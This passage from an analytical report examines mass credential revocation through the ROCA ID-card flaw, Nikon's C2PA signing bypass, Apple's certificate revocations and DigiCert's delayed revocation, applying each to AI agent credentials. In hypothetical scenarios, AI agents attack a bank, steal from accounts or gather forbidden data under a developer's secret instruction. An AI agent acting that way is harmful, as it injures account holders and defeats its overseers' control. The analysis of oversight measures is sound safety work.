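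Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith’s Attack* (2017), found that software on chips made by Infineon did not choose its primes randomly enough. It built each one from a formula:

*p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)*

Here *M* is a fixed, known number, "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*, and only *k* and *a* vary. For the 2,048-bit keys on Estonian cards, *M* is the product of the first 126 primes. *M* is almost as large as *p*, which leaves little room for *k* to vary.

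The formula leaves a fingerprint in the public key. For example, suppose *M* is 210, the product of the first four primes. Dividing powers of 65537 by 210 gives only 12 different remainders, including 17, 83 and 151. The formula could therefore produce the primes 227 (210 + 17) and 293 (210 + 83). Their product, 66,511, leaves a remainder of 151 when divided by 210. The product of two such primes always leaves one of the same 12 remainders, whereas the product of two ordinary large primes could leave any of 48.

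With an *M* this small, a quarter of ordinary keys would pass the test by chance. With the *M* used for 512-bit keys, the chance is 1 in 2^154, and it is even smaller for longer keys. The real test takes microseconds, and Nemec and colleagues found no false positives in a million keys. A verifier can run it on any certificate it receives.

An attacker can run the same test to choose targets, then guess *a* and use a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith to find *k*. Trying every *a* would take too long, but Nemec and colleagues replaced *M* with one of its smaller divisors, which greatly reduced the number of guesses. Breaking one 2,048-bit key would take at most 141 years on a single processor core, and half that on average. Splitting the work across 10,000 cores would reduce the maximum to about five days. Renting the computers would cost up to about $40,000. The cryptographers Daniel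 Bernstein and Tanja Lange thought that graphics cards might reduce the average to $2,000 in energy, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

Breaking all 760,000 cards would have cost about $15 billion, at an average of $20,000 each. An attacker would more likely have picked a few valuable targets, but the authorities could not know which ones.

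The flaw, known as ROCA, was in the software that generated the keys, and not every Infineon chip used that software. Nemec and colleagues found no weak keys on six payment cards with Infineon chips. In their random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 55% had weak keys. So did all 4,414 sampled e-residents, who are foreigners with an Estonian digital identity. None of the 30,471 people sampled from Estonia's separate mobile-phone system had weak keys. Revoking by chip maker would have disabled some safe cards, but testing the public key could separate weak keys from safe ones.

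### From the warning to the suspension

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw at the beginning of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing, according to *ROCA* (2017), an account by their laboratory, CRoCS. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) learned of the flaw only when the researchers got in touch on 30 August. RIA complained in its review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), that neither the vendor nor the international warning systems had alerted it. Those systems were designed for incidents that had already done damage, and this flaw had done none.

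Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company that worked on the repair, estimated that replacing the cards would have taken at least a year. Estonia also could not load safe keys onto the cards from outside, because keys for legally binding signatures have to be generated on the card and never leave it. But the chips could also generate elliptic-curve keys, using code that the flaw did not affect. A software update could therefore make each card create new keys, and the issuer would sign new certificates for them. RIA's review concluded that Estonia would have suffered much more if the chips had not supported this second type of key.

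Estonia already had a system for updating cards over the internet, which it had once used to replace incorrectly coded certificates. Anyone with a card reader could renew at home. The system had never handled so many cards, and banks, hospitals and other services had to change their own software to accept the new keys.

While engineers worked on the update, the authorities made the attack harder by closing the public database of keys. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes this step in its *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2017* (2018) without naming the country, but the details match Estonia's. Closing the database disabled no cards, but it was only a partial defence because a card also reveals its public key to any service that receives its certificate.

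The update was ready on 25 October. The next day, RIA said in *E-services are preparing for ID-card updating* (2017) that it would suspend the remaining cards in the second week of November. It advised health workers not to renew yet, because some of their systems could not read renewed cards. Mass renewal began on 31 October and immediately ran into technical problems.

On 2 November the government brought the suspension forward to midnight the next day, 65 days after the researchers' warning. Its statement on ID.ee (2017), the identity card's website, reported no known identity theft through the flaw. But the same chips were in use around the world, and the publicity had drawn the attention of criminal networks with the means to exploit them. The full paper had also been public since 30 October.

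### Suspension with a way back

The Estonian bank LHV told customers in *Important information for ID-card users* (2017) that they could not use a suspended card to log in to online banking. For anyone trying to log in that weekend, suspension had the same effect as revocation. But holders of suspended cards could still use the renewal service to put new keys and certificates on the same card, which RIA gave as its reason for suspending the certificates first. RIA set 31 March 2018 as the deadline for renewal and planned to revoke the remaining certificates the next day.

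Estonia never put the weak keys back into service. Every card that returned to use had new keys, so the authorities did not have to investigate holders and decide which ones to trust again.

The main constraint was that the renewal system could serve only about 1,000 people at a time, so the government gave priority to about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, including doctors, justice officials and registry staff. According to RIA's notice of Friday 3 November 2017, only people who used their cards at work every day could renew online from noon that day until Monday morning. The authorities contacted these people directly. Anyone else with an urgent need had to go to a police service point.

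The government also reduced demand by announcing who did not need to renew. People could still use a suspended card to travel, to collect prescriptions and as a shop loyalty card. About 120,000 of the suspended cards belonged to children, according to RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated* (2017). The police still had to notify everyone whose card they had suspended, and many confused parents contacted the police after receiving letters about their children's cards.

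| Date | Cards renewed in total | How |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2017 | 120,000 | 92,000 online, 28,000 in person |
| 10 November 2017 | 200,000 | Nearly 150,000 online, the rest in person |
| 8 December 2017 | About 327,000 | Online and at service points |
| 31 March 2018 | 494,000 | Online and at service points |

The figures for 10 November come from ERR News' *President Kaljulaid* and those for December from RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). For technical reasons, holders of 18,000 older cards could renew them only in person, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*. Even holders of renewed cards could not expect to encrypt documents again before the end of the year, according to ERR News' *272,000 renew ID card certificates, authorities say busiest time over*.

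On 1 April 2018 the government revoked the certificates on almost 300,000 cards that nobody had renewed. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that people renewed 95% of the cards they used electronically. Only about 30,000 of the cards whose certificates were revoked had been used electronically in the previous year, because people who depended on their cards had renewed them during the five months between suspension and revocation.

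Other countries with the same chips revoked certificates outright. ENISA estimates that issuers across the EU revoked about 18 million certificates because of the flaw, and knew of no attacks beyond demonstrations. Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that other countries had shut down their digital identities and "absolutely nothing happened", because people there did not depend on them. In Estonia, immediate revocation would have disrupted health systems, tax services, government documents and payments, according to *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts involved in the response.

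Suspension blocked many of the same services, so it alone cannot explain why the damage stayed small. The two months of preparation mattered at least as much. By the time the cards stopped working, engineers had built the repair, many services had adapted to it, and roughly 70,000 people had renewed. People could also switch to the mobile-phone system, which gained 26,000 users, bringing its total to 160,000.

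Documents signed before the suspension stayed valid. Legally binding signatures in Estonia carry a timestamp, so a holder could prove that a signature was made before the flaw became known.

### Nikon's signed fakes

In Nikon's case, the keys were sound but the camera used them wrongly. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera sign each picture so that others can check where it came from. Nikon first offered this on the Z6III with firmware 2.00, released on 27 August 2025. The feature was mainly for news organisations and photographers whose pictures have to be trusted. To use it, an owner registered for the Nikon Authenticity Service and installed a certificate on the camera.

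Within about a week a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found a way around it. The camera can combine several pictures into one, a mode called multiple exposure, and it lets the user choose an existing file as the first picture. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera did not check whether that file was authentic before signing the result. Horshack later got it to sign an image made entirely by AI, of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the steps:

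1. Horshack converted the AI image into Nikon's own file format for unprocessed pictures.
2. He put the converted data into the shell of a genuine file from a second Z6III, one that did not sign its pictures.
3. He used that file as the base of a multiple exposure on a Z6III that did have a certificate.
4. The camera signed the combined picture, and a checking service accepted it as authentic.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported the next day. Nikon stopped issuing certificates but, unlike Estonia, did not suspend those already issued. New users could not install a certificate, but cameras that already had one could still sign images, including fakes. Nikon then emailed registered users to say that it would revoke every certificate issued for the service, according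 to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

The class was therefore every Z6III whose owner had enrolled. The Z6III was the first Nikon camera to support the service, and Nikon stopped the service little more than a week after it began. Few people can have depended on it by then, so Nikon could revoke every certificate and accept the disruption, which Estonia could not have done.

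Even then, some checking sites accepted the false images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Nikon could revoke its certificates, but it could not make other companies' software check whether they had been revoked.

It is unclear what Nikon told owners about the genuine photographs they had already signed. A verification site that rejects every picture signed under a revoked certificate would reject these along with the fakes, while one that accepts anything signed before the revocation would accept the fakes too.

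Timestamps solved this problem in Estonia because nobody was thought to have forged a signature before the flaw became known. They would not help with Nikon's pictures, because the camera had the fault from the first day of the service and could have produced genuine photographs and fakes on the same day. If the signed data recorded that a picture was a multiple exposure, sites could refuse only those pictures and still accept most news photographs. Nikon promised a fix and further announcements, but it is unclear whether the service has resumed.

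### Testing whether a fault is shared

Both product flaws were easy to attribute to a class. A single test showed whether an Estonian card's public key had the fingerprint. Nikon's flaw appeared only when someone used one unusual mode in a way most owners never would. But the camera's software followed fixed rules, so anyone with another Z6III on the same firmware could repeat the steps and expect the same result.

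A language model can behave differently each time it receives the same task, and its behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. Suppose an agent on v2 with a browser tool attacks a bank. The developer repeats the task 100 times in each of four setups and counts the runs in which the agent attacks:

| | With the browser tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version v1 | 2 | 0 |
| Version v2 | 40 | 1 |

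These invented results would suggest that the fault comes from combining v2 with the browser tool. If 150,000 of the 600,000 agents on v2 had the tool, revoking the v2 issuer would also stop 450,000 agents that rarely showed the fault. Removing the tool might be enough. If v1 had also attacked 40 times with the tool, version would be the wrong basis for revocation, because revoking v2 would leave dangerous agents running on v1.

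The 0 in the table is also weaker evidence than a clean result from the key test. If v1 attacked once in every 1,000 runs, 100 runs would still show no attacks about 90% of the time. The developer would need about 3,000 runs without an attack to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. Even that might not be low enough for 400,000 agents, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 400 attacks a day if each agent did one such task daily. The runs also cover only the tasks somebody thought of testing.

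Versions may also differ only in how often they misbehave, as the Claude models did in Anthropic's simulation. No test could sort those models into faulty and sound ones the way the fingerprint sorted keys, so someone would have to decide what rate was too high.

### Renewal for agents

Renewing certificates would be less useful for a faulty AI model than it was in Estonia, where a new key repaired the card. An agent running v2 would still be running v2 after it received a new key. The issuer would have to confirm that the agent had moved to another version before renewing its certificate, and the operator might have a reason to lie about it. Estonian cardholders had no such reason, since the flaw endangered them.

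A developer could still keep an older version ready to take over, much as the chips had a second type of key. If v1 did not share the fault, the v2 issuer could suspend all 600,000 agents and the v1 issuer could admit each one as it switched. Suppose checking an agent took a minute and the developer could check 1,000 at a time. Checking all of them would take ten hours, but checking 35,000 priority agents, such as those that hospitals depend on, would take 35 minutes.

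The developer would need a list of those agents in advance, because the certificate designs described earlier don't record how urgently each agent is needed. Priority should only determine the order in which the developer checks the agents, since an urgently needed agent, such as one that schedules operations, may still be unsafe.

Verifiers would also have to be ready to accept the replacement credentials. Estonia's health workers had to delay renewing because their systems could not read the new certificates. A hospital that had never accepted the v1 issuer would reject an agent that had switched from v2 to v1, even after the developer had cleared it.

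If the developer preferred to repair v2, it would have to repeat the thousands of runs to show that the repair worked, whereas the key test could show this for an Estonian card in microseconds. The corrected model might also fail in situations where v2 had not.

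## Apple's revocation of Facebook's and Google's app certificates

In January 2019 Apple revoked certificates that Facebook and Google used to run their own apps on employees' iPhones. Apple acted because the two companies had broken a rule, whereas Estonia and Nikon acted because a product was faulty. Facebook and Google had each used a certificate meant for employees to give the public an app that monitored what people did on their phones. The revocations also disabled internal apps that were within the rules, including shuttle timetable apps and test versions of Gmail.

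### One certificate for all the internal apps

An iPhone runs only software signed under a certificate from Apple. Most apps come from the App Store, where Apple reviews them first. A company that wants apps for its own staff can instead join the Apple Developer Enterprise Program and distribute them itself. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* and Apple's guide to distributing in-house apps describe the process:

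1. Apple issues the company a distribution certificate.
2. The company signs each app with the matching private key and adds a provisioning profile, a file that allows the app to run on the devices the company authorises.
3. An employee installs the app from the company's website or through the system that manages its phones.
4. When the employee first opens the app, the phone asks Apple's OCSP server about the certificate. If Apple has revoked it, the app does not open.

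In the fourth step, the phone checks the certificate rather than the individual app. If a company has signed 40 apps with one certificate, revoking it stops all 40, regardless of what each app does. According to Apple's *Certificates overview*, the company then has to sign new versions with a new certificate and redistribute them. Apps in the App Store keep working because they depend on a different type of certificate.

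The guide also says that a phone stores Apple's answer for three to seven days, and checks again only after the answer has expired and the phone restarted. Under that rule, many of Facebook's internal apps should have kept opening for days, but they failed across the company by the next morning. Apple may have had a faster check that the guide leaves out, or the rules may have differed in 2019. *Cannot Validate a Managed In-House App*, from the phone-management software company Jamf, describes periodic checks that an in-house app must pass before it will open.

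### The research apps

On 29 January 2019 the technology news site TechCrunch reported on an app called Facebook Research. Facebook had paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install it and let it track their phone and web use, according to Fortune's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019). EFF, a digital rights group, objected that Facebook had told users to change their phone settings in a way that undermined basic security.

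Facebook replied that participants had given permission and that fewer than 5% were teenagers, all with signed parental consent forms. The journalist Casey Newton, in a column that Canal Meio reproduces, described the consent form as a screen that anyone could quickly tap past.

Google also used an enterprise certificate to distribute a similar app, Screenwise Meter, to the public. Kelleher (2019) noted that, unlike Facebook's app, it let users pause the monitoring.

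### From Tuesday night to Thursday night

Newton dates the revocation of Facebook's certificate to Tuesday night, while Meyer (2019), in *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*, dates it to Wednesday. On Wednesday morning, many employees found that their calendars, campus maps and shuttle timetables did not work, and neither did Workplace and Messenger, which they used to talk to colleagues. Daily Monitor's *Who has the power in an app dispute?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that Apple cut off 35,000 workers from the internal apps and that Facebook lost hours of work.

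Developers also lost the test versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Anyone who wanted those apps on an iPhone had to download the public version, according to Gruber (2019). The public versions were unaffected, although a long interruption could have delayed their updates. On Wednesday, Facebook executive Pedro Canahuati told staff that the company was working with Apple to restore its most critical apps immediately, according to MobileSyrup (2019).

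Google disabled Screenwise Meter on iPhones the same day, called its use of the enterprise programme a mistake and apologised, but Apple still revoked Google's certificate on Thursday. Android Authority's *First Facebook, now Google's internal iOS apps are blocked by Apple* (2019) reported the revocation at 5:51 p.m. Eastern time. According to 9to5Mac, test versions of Maps, Gmail and Hangouts stopped working, along with apps for Google's staff buses and café. Google described a "temporary disruption" to some of its corporate apps, and the apps were working again within a few hours.

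Facebook waited longer. In a Thursday memo, published in full in Business Insider's *Facebook defends paying people to monitor them through its controversial app*, Canahuati wrote that Apple had agreed "early this morning" to a new certificate. Facebook then had to rebuild a few dozen apps. It started with the six it considered most important, including Workplace and Mobile Home, an employee information app. Staff had to reinstall these apps. The New York Times report dates the restoration to late Thursday, so some employees probably waited most of that day for working apps.

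Apple gave no public explanation for restoring either company's access so soon.

### What the revocations stopped

Facebook's research app could not run on iPhones once Apple revoked Facebook's certificate, but the app may already have been out of use. Facebook suggested that it had withdrawn the app itself. Apple said it had forcibly removed the app on Tuesday, according to ITPro's *Apple strips Facebook of enterprise certificates after ‘Research’ app furore*. If Facebook was right, the revocation mainly prevented Facebook from bringing the app back under the same certificate.

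Google had disabled Screenwise Meter the day before Apple revoked its certificate, so the revocation had even less to stop than at Facebook. The immediate effect was almost entirely on apps that had followed the rules.

Apple's decision also did nothing on other companies' phones. Facebook continued its research app on Android, where Apple's certificates play no part.

### A defect of the certificate

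The shutdown of unrelated apps can look like a design fault, because a separate credential for each app would have let Apple stop Facebook's research app while its shuttle app kept running. The two apps had nothing in common except Facebook's signature, and MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019) reported that Facebook needed the revoked certificate to run all its internal apps.

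Apple can now revoke its approval of a single Mac app without necessarily affecting the developer's other apps. Under the enterprise programme licence that Apple (2025) published in October, a developer can upload a Mac app for a security scan and receive a digital "ticket" for it. Apple can revoke the ticket if it suspects that the app is malicious or that someone has compromised the developer's signature. It can also revoke the developer's certificate.

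Facebook might have limited the damage by putting the research app under a separate certificate. Apple's current guide allows a company to have two independent distribution certificates at once, mainly so that it can move its apps to the second before the first expires. But separate certificates help only if the issuer is willing to revoke only one of them. In its statement, Apple threatened rule-breakers with the loss of their "certificates", and Canahuati's memo also used the plural. The 2025 licence lets Apple suspend a company's rights under the whole programme if it suspects the company of distributing apps in breach of the agreement.

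### Pressure on the company

Apple may have wanted the wider effect. It objected to how Facebook had used its membership of the programme, and it said that any developer who distributed apps to consumers this way would lose its certificates. Blocking only the research app would have deprived Facebook of nothing it was entitled to, and Facebook could have signed another forbidden app the next day.

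Losing the internal apps gave thousands of employees a reason to complain to their managers. Some blamed Apple and others blamed their own company. One employee told reporters that Facebook could not expect good press while "continuing to not play by the rules", according to Gizmodo (2019). Will Strafach, a security researcher, told Bloomberg that Facebook would suffer consequences "for the first time in a while".

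The evidence that pressure from Apple changed the companies' conduct is weaker than the speed of events suggests. Meyer reports that both companies withdrew their iPhone apps after TechCrunch's articles, before Apple revoked their certificates. Google apologised after seeing Apple penalise Facebook, so fear of the same penalty may have made it act faster. But bad publicity could also explain why both companies acted within a day.

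Canahuati still defended the research as "a valid method of market research" and accepted only that Apple believed Facebook had broken its terms. He wrote that Facebook had worked with Apple to address any issues, but did not say what Facebook had promised in return for the new certificate.

The threat of revocation may do more to prevent misuse than to end it. Northwestern University's *Enterprise App Publishing (In-House Distribution)* warns staff that misuse could lead Apple to disable every enterprise app across the university. The university's developers cannot administer its Apple accounts, and a central team issues each approved project only the certificates and profiles it needs. Fear of revocation may not be the only reason for this central control, which also protects the signing keys from theft.

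Credentials that each covered fewer apps would weaken this incentive. If a company could put a risky app under its own certificate, losing that certificate would do the company little harm, and nobody running the shuttle app would have a reason to object to the risk. Apple's broad certificates made one team's misconduct a problem for the whole company, but revoking them also stopped unrelated work.

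### Who would bear the loss with agents

Revocation suited Facebook's case unusually well because it mainly harmed Facebook, which had broken the rule, and hardly affected its public users.

Revoking a developer-wide agent credential would often have the opposite effect. Suppose the hypothetical developer's 1,000,000 agents work for 2,000 customers, 500 for each, and all depend on the developer's one intermediate. The developer secretly instructs the 10,000 agents at 20 of those companies to collect data that a bank's rules forbid them to take. If the root revokes the intermediate to punish the developer, it also stops 990,000 agents at the 1,980 companies that had no part in the scheme. Those companies may complain to the developer, but their invoices and payroll are delayed while the developer negotiates.

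A separate credential for the developer's internal agents would be closer to the certificates Apple revoked. Suppose the developer also runs 5,000 agents for its own accounting, testing and office work, under an issuer that serves no customers. Revoking that issuer would put pressure on the developer without interrupting its customers' work. But it would not stop the forbidden data collection, so the root would still need a way to block the 10,000 agents involved.

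Pressure also works only if the developer can fix the problem quickly. Facebook and Google could withdraw an app in a day. If v2 had a dangerous tendency, the developer might need weeks to train and test a corrected version. Keeping its harmless agents out of service would not necessarily speed up the repair.

Restoring service could be easier for agents than it was for Facebook's apps. An iPhone app contains its signature, so Facebook had to rebuild its apps and ask staff to reinstall them. An agent that renews its certificate every hour could switch to another issuer that verifiers accept, and no one would have to reinstall the program.

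### An issuer that may also be a rival

Unlike DigiNotar's customers, Facebook could not get its iPhone certificates from another CA, because Apple both issues the certificates and makes the phones that check them. This gave Apple unusually fast and complete control over revocation. It also meant that Facebook had to negotiate with a company that competed with it for staff and new technology, and whose chief executive had publicly criticised Facebook's handling of personal data.

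The 2025 licence leaves a company little protection in such a dispute. Apple may revoke any certificate "at any time, in its sole discretion". The licence's examples include stolen keys, malicious software and breaches of the agreement, but the final example covers any case where Apple has reason to believe revocation is prudent or necessary. Under the licence, Apple is not liable for business a company loses through taking part in the programme, and it may develop apps that compete with the company's own.

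In a New York Times column quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple’s Slightly Uncomfortable Power of Good*, Kevin Roose found it troubling that Apple could punish a competitor on its own authority, with little explanation and no appeal. But he thought this decision was hard to fault because Facebook had broken a published rule. Google admitted that it had made a mistake, which supports the same view of its case. Apple imposed the same penalty on both companies and lifted it within days, which does not look like an attempt to cripple a rival.

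Google got its apps back within hours, while Facebook took at least a day. Google had apologised and Facebook had defended its research, but Google also paid Apple billions of dollars to be the default search engine in Safari. Apple did not explain the difference, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of this affected the timing.

On 7 February three US senators wrote to Apple and Google, calling on them to do more to protect customers from intrusive monitoring (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal, & Markey Demand Answers on Facebook’s Monitoring of Teens*, 2019). An issuer of agent credentials could face similar demands after an incident, and might revoke more credentials than necessary to show that it was taking action.

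An issuer can also revoke credentials by mistake. In August 2020, Apple revoked the certificates of Charlie Monroe, an independent developer, without warning. According to *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps* on Michael Tsai's blog, all his apps stopped opening, although customers could still buy them in the App Store. Setapp's *What if your app stopped working?* describes the revocation as an automated mistake. Facebook had executives who could negotiate with Apple overnight, but a small agent developer might have only a support form.

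In 2026 an Apple server that checks apps also began returning errors, and developers could not open their own apps on their phones. One participant in *ppq.apple.com returning 502 Bad Gateway*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, reported that the fault had affected an app used across a company. Apple fixed the fault the same day.

Some companies that control agents' access already sell their own agents. Microsoft, for example, can disable another publisher's blueprint in every tenant, and it also offers customers its own Copilot agents. Rules could let such an issuer stop a dangerous class of agents immediately but require it to give the developer written reasons and a prompt appeal to someone outside the company. Those safeguards would not have kept Monroe's apps running, but they could shorten a mistaken shutdown and make it harder to use revocation against a rival.

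Letting developers apply to a second issuer would also reduce the first issuer's power, but the second would need to know why the first refused them.

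## Choosing how large a class to revoke

An issuer that finds harmful agents in a large class can revoke the whole class at once, or leave it running while somebody looks for the harmful agents one by one. A simple rule is to revoke the class when the harm prevented exceeds the loss to harmless agents until they are restored:

*H × d × (T − D) > N × c × R*

The left side is the harm prevented. *H* is the number of harmful agents in the class, *d* is the harm each does per hour, *T* is how many hours it would take to find and stop them individually, and *D* is the revocation delay in hours. The right side is the loss to harmless agents. *N* is their number, *c* is what each loses per hour out of service, and *R* is how many hours pass before they are working again.

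A large class can pass this test even when revoking a smaller one would stop the same harmful agents while doing less harm. The issuer should therefore estimate the benefit and harm of revoking each possible class and choose the one with the largest net benefit.

### Sixty harmful agents on platform P

Suppose 60 of the hypothetical developer's agents are stealing from bank accounts. All 60 run v2 on platform P, and each does $5,000 of harm an hour. Investigators would need 20 hours to identify them individually, and all 60 would stay active until then. Immediate revocation would prevent 60 × $5,000 × 20 = $6 million of harm. Revoking each harmless agent in the class would cost $2 an hour for 10 hours, or $20.

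| Class revoked | Harmless agents stopped | Their loss | Net gain | Search time at which revocation breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 on platform P | 199,940 | $4 million | $2 million | 13 hours |
| All of platform P | 499,940 | $10 million | −$4 million | 33 hours |
| All of v2 | 599,940 | $12 million | −$6 million | 40 hours |
| All the developer's agents | 999,940 | $20 million | −$14 million | 67 hours |

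Only revoking v2 on P is worthwhile. The larger classes contain the same 60 harmful agents, so revoking them would stop more harmless agents without preventing more harm. But the developer can revoke v2 on P in one step only if that combination has its own issuer or label. If the smallest class it could revoke were all of v2, it would do better to revoke nothing and search for the harmful agents.

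A longer search makes revocation more attractive. Together, the 60 agents do $300,000 of harm an hour, so in a five-hour search they would do $1.5 million, less than the cost of revoking any of the four classes. In a 48-hour search they would do $14.4 million. Revoking all of v2 would then bring a net gain of $2.4 million, but revoking only v2 on P would bring $10.4 million.

The $2 million gain could easily disappear, for example if harmless agents lost $3 an hour instead of $2. If the issuer let one-hour certificates expire, the harmful agents would keep working for 45 minutes on average and do another $225,000 of harm. If investigators found harmful agents at a steady rate and stopped each one immediately, the average one would run for only about 10 hours, so revocation would prevent about $3 million of harm and cost $4 million.

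The example also assumes that harmless agents return in half the time it takes to find the harmful ones. That is possible if the developer can repair the whole class at once, for instance by removing a faulty tool. Suppose instead that the developer has to check agents one at a time over 20 hours and releases each one it clears. The average harmless agent is then out for 10 hours, at a total cost of $4 million. Without revocation, the same checks would find the average harmful agent in 10 hours, so revocation prevents only $3 million of harm. A faster or slower search changes the cost and the harm prevented in the same proportion, so revocation is worthwhile only if the harmful agents do more harm per hour than is lost by stopping the harmless ones. Here the harmful agents do $300,000 of harm per hour, and stopping the harmless ones loses $400,000 per hour.

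### If the fault may reach platform Q

The investigators may not know whether the fault is limited to platform P. If the fault is in v2 itself and occurs at the same rate on Q, 120 of Q's 400,000 v2 agents are harmful. Leaving all 400,000 running for 20 hours would then allow $12 million of harm, while revoking them would cost harmless agents $8 million. If those were the only choices, the developer should also revoke v2 on Q when it puts the chance of a shared fault above two-thirds.

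The developer could also revoke in stages, first revoking v2 on P and then watching Q for two hours. If the fault is shared, the wait allows $1.2 million of extra harm before the developer revokes v2 on Q too. If it isn't, the wait avoids an $8 million loss. On these figures, the developer should skip the wait only if it is at least 87% sure that the fault is shared. However, two hours may be too short for a clear answer, and an attacker directing agents on Q could see P's agents fail and speed up the thefts.

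### Losses that the rule leaves out

A single customer's losses can determine whether revocation is worthwhile. Suppose 100 of the harmless agents on v2 and P schedule operations for a hospital service, and each hour without one of them costs the hospitals $5,000. Over 10 hours the hospitals lose $5 million, more than the customers of the other 199,840 harmless agents lose together. The total loss rises to about $9 million, so revocation is no longer worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile again if the developer can restore the hospital agents within four hours by giving them priority, as Estonia did with its doctors.

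A price per hour is a poor measure if a patient might die. The developer could enter a large sum for each death, but the answer would then depend mostly on that sum. A limit set in advance is easier to apply in an emergency, for example that nobody stops hospital agents until staff are ready to take over their work. Lives may also be at risk if harmful agents keep running. If they were altering prescriptions, the developer should not wait for an estimate of what its customers would lose in unpaid invoices.

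The $2 an hour covers only the agents that stop. A purchasing agent on v1 might sit idle because the agent that checks its stock runs on v2. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach, so the developer may not know about such connections. Websites depend on each other in a similar way. After a large revocation in 2024, *Third Parties and Certificate Revocations* (Calvano, 2024) called it a mystery how many sites and third-party services would be affected. If half the agents that stopped each held up one other agent, with the same loss per agent, the total loss would rise from $4 million to $6 million, which would cancel the gain.

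The rule also counts a dollar lost the same whoever loses it. Revoking v2 on P would save people with bank accounts $6 million and cost the developer's customers $4 million. Those customers have good reason to resist the revocation, and the developer depends on them to estimate the cost of an hour's interruption.

### DigiCert's five-day revocation

The revocation that Calvano studied shows how customers' losses can delay action. Before DigiCert issues a website certificate, it checks that the customer controls the domain. One way to prove control is to add a record containing a random value to the domain's settings. In one version, the value must begin with an underscore so that it can never match a real domain name, but DigiCert had sometimes left the underscore out. DigiCert (2024) described the odds of a match as practically negligible, but the CA/Browser Forum's rules still required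 the company to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours, without exception.

SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* gives the totals as 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers. BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test* reports that the certificate count was probably too high because DigiCert had not adequately recorded whether the underscore was present. Some customers therefore probably had to replace certificates that had nothing wrong with them.

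DigiCert's first report on Mozilla Bugzilla, a public site where CAs report their mistakes, predicted no delay. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, a second report on the same site, explains why there was one:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert told customers that it would revoke their certificates within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learned that a customer, Alegeus, had asked a court to stop it |
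| 30 July, about 19:00 | The court temporarily prohibited the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decided to allow delays of up to 120 hours |
| 31 July | Customers applied for extensions in large numbers |
| 1 August | DigiCert gave up sorting the applications and postponed every revocation unless the customer had finished replacing the certificate |
| 3 August, about 19:30 | DigiCert revoked the remaining website certificates |

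DigiCert meant the extensions to be exceptional and offered them on its status page to operators of critical infrastructure who explained their circumstances and gave a completion date (DigiCert, 2024). But after DigiCert made an exception for one customer, many others asked for one, and it could not tell quickly enough which of them really needed it. It later acknowledged that most customers probably did not qualify.

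Chrome's representatives told DigiCert that they had no authority to grant exceptions and left the decision to the company. They agreed that customers faced real difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure, but worried that delayed revocation was becoming routine.

Some participants in the discussion thought DigiCert had caused the problem by giving customers notice. One argued that the company could have avoided it by revoking every certificate first and telling customers afterwards. Another wanted DigiCert to promise never to delay a revocation deliberately and to ban customers who went to court to stop one. DigiCert replied that it did not think it could restrict anyone's right to use the courts, and that emergency delays might still be necessary.

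Revoking without notice over a missing underscore would have been hard to justify, because it would have prevented almost no immediate harm and some customers ran critical services. By the rule above, DigiCert should not have revoked at all. The argument for revoking anyway is that CAs may follow strict rules less carefully if they can argue about the harm each time.

The argument for acting before giving notice is much stronger when agents are stealing money. Notice would warn whoever controls them, and in the example, if a court order delayed revocation by 20 hours, all the harm would already be done. DigiCert's delay did little damage because nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw, so it is not evidence that a court or an issuer would wait as long during an attack.

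DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand. Some never saw its warnings, and others mistook the email for phishing. Even some customers with automatic systems could not finish in 24 hours. DigiCert promised to support a system that lets a CA prompt customers' software to renew early, but this would not help customers without such software.

### Ways to reduce the loss

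Giving each customer its own issuer would make the classes much smaller. The developer's 2,000 customers have an average of 100 agents each on v2 and P. If the 60 harmful agents belonged to 60 different customers, revoking those customers' issuers for v2 on P would stop about 6,000 agents, and stopping the harmless ones would cost about $119,000. Investigators would only have to trace each theft to a customer, which may be quicker than tracing it to an agent. But the developer would have to run 2,000 issuers for this combination alone and protect their signing keys.

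Smaller classes help only if the harmful agents are concentrated in a few of them. If the developer divided the 200,000 agents at random among 20 issuers, the 60 harmful ones would probably be spread over about 19, and revoking every agent from those issuers would spare few of the harmless ones.

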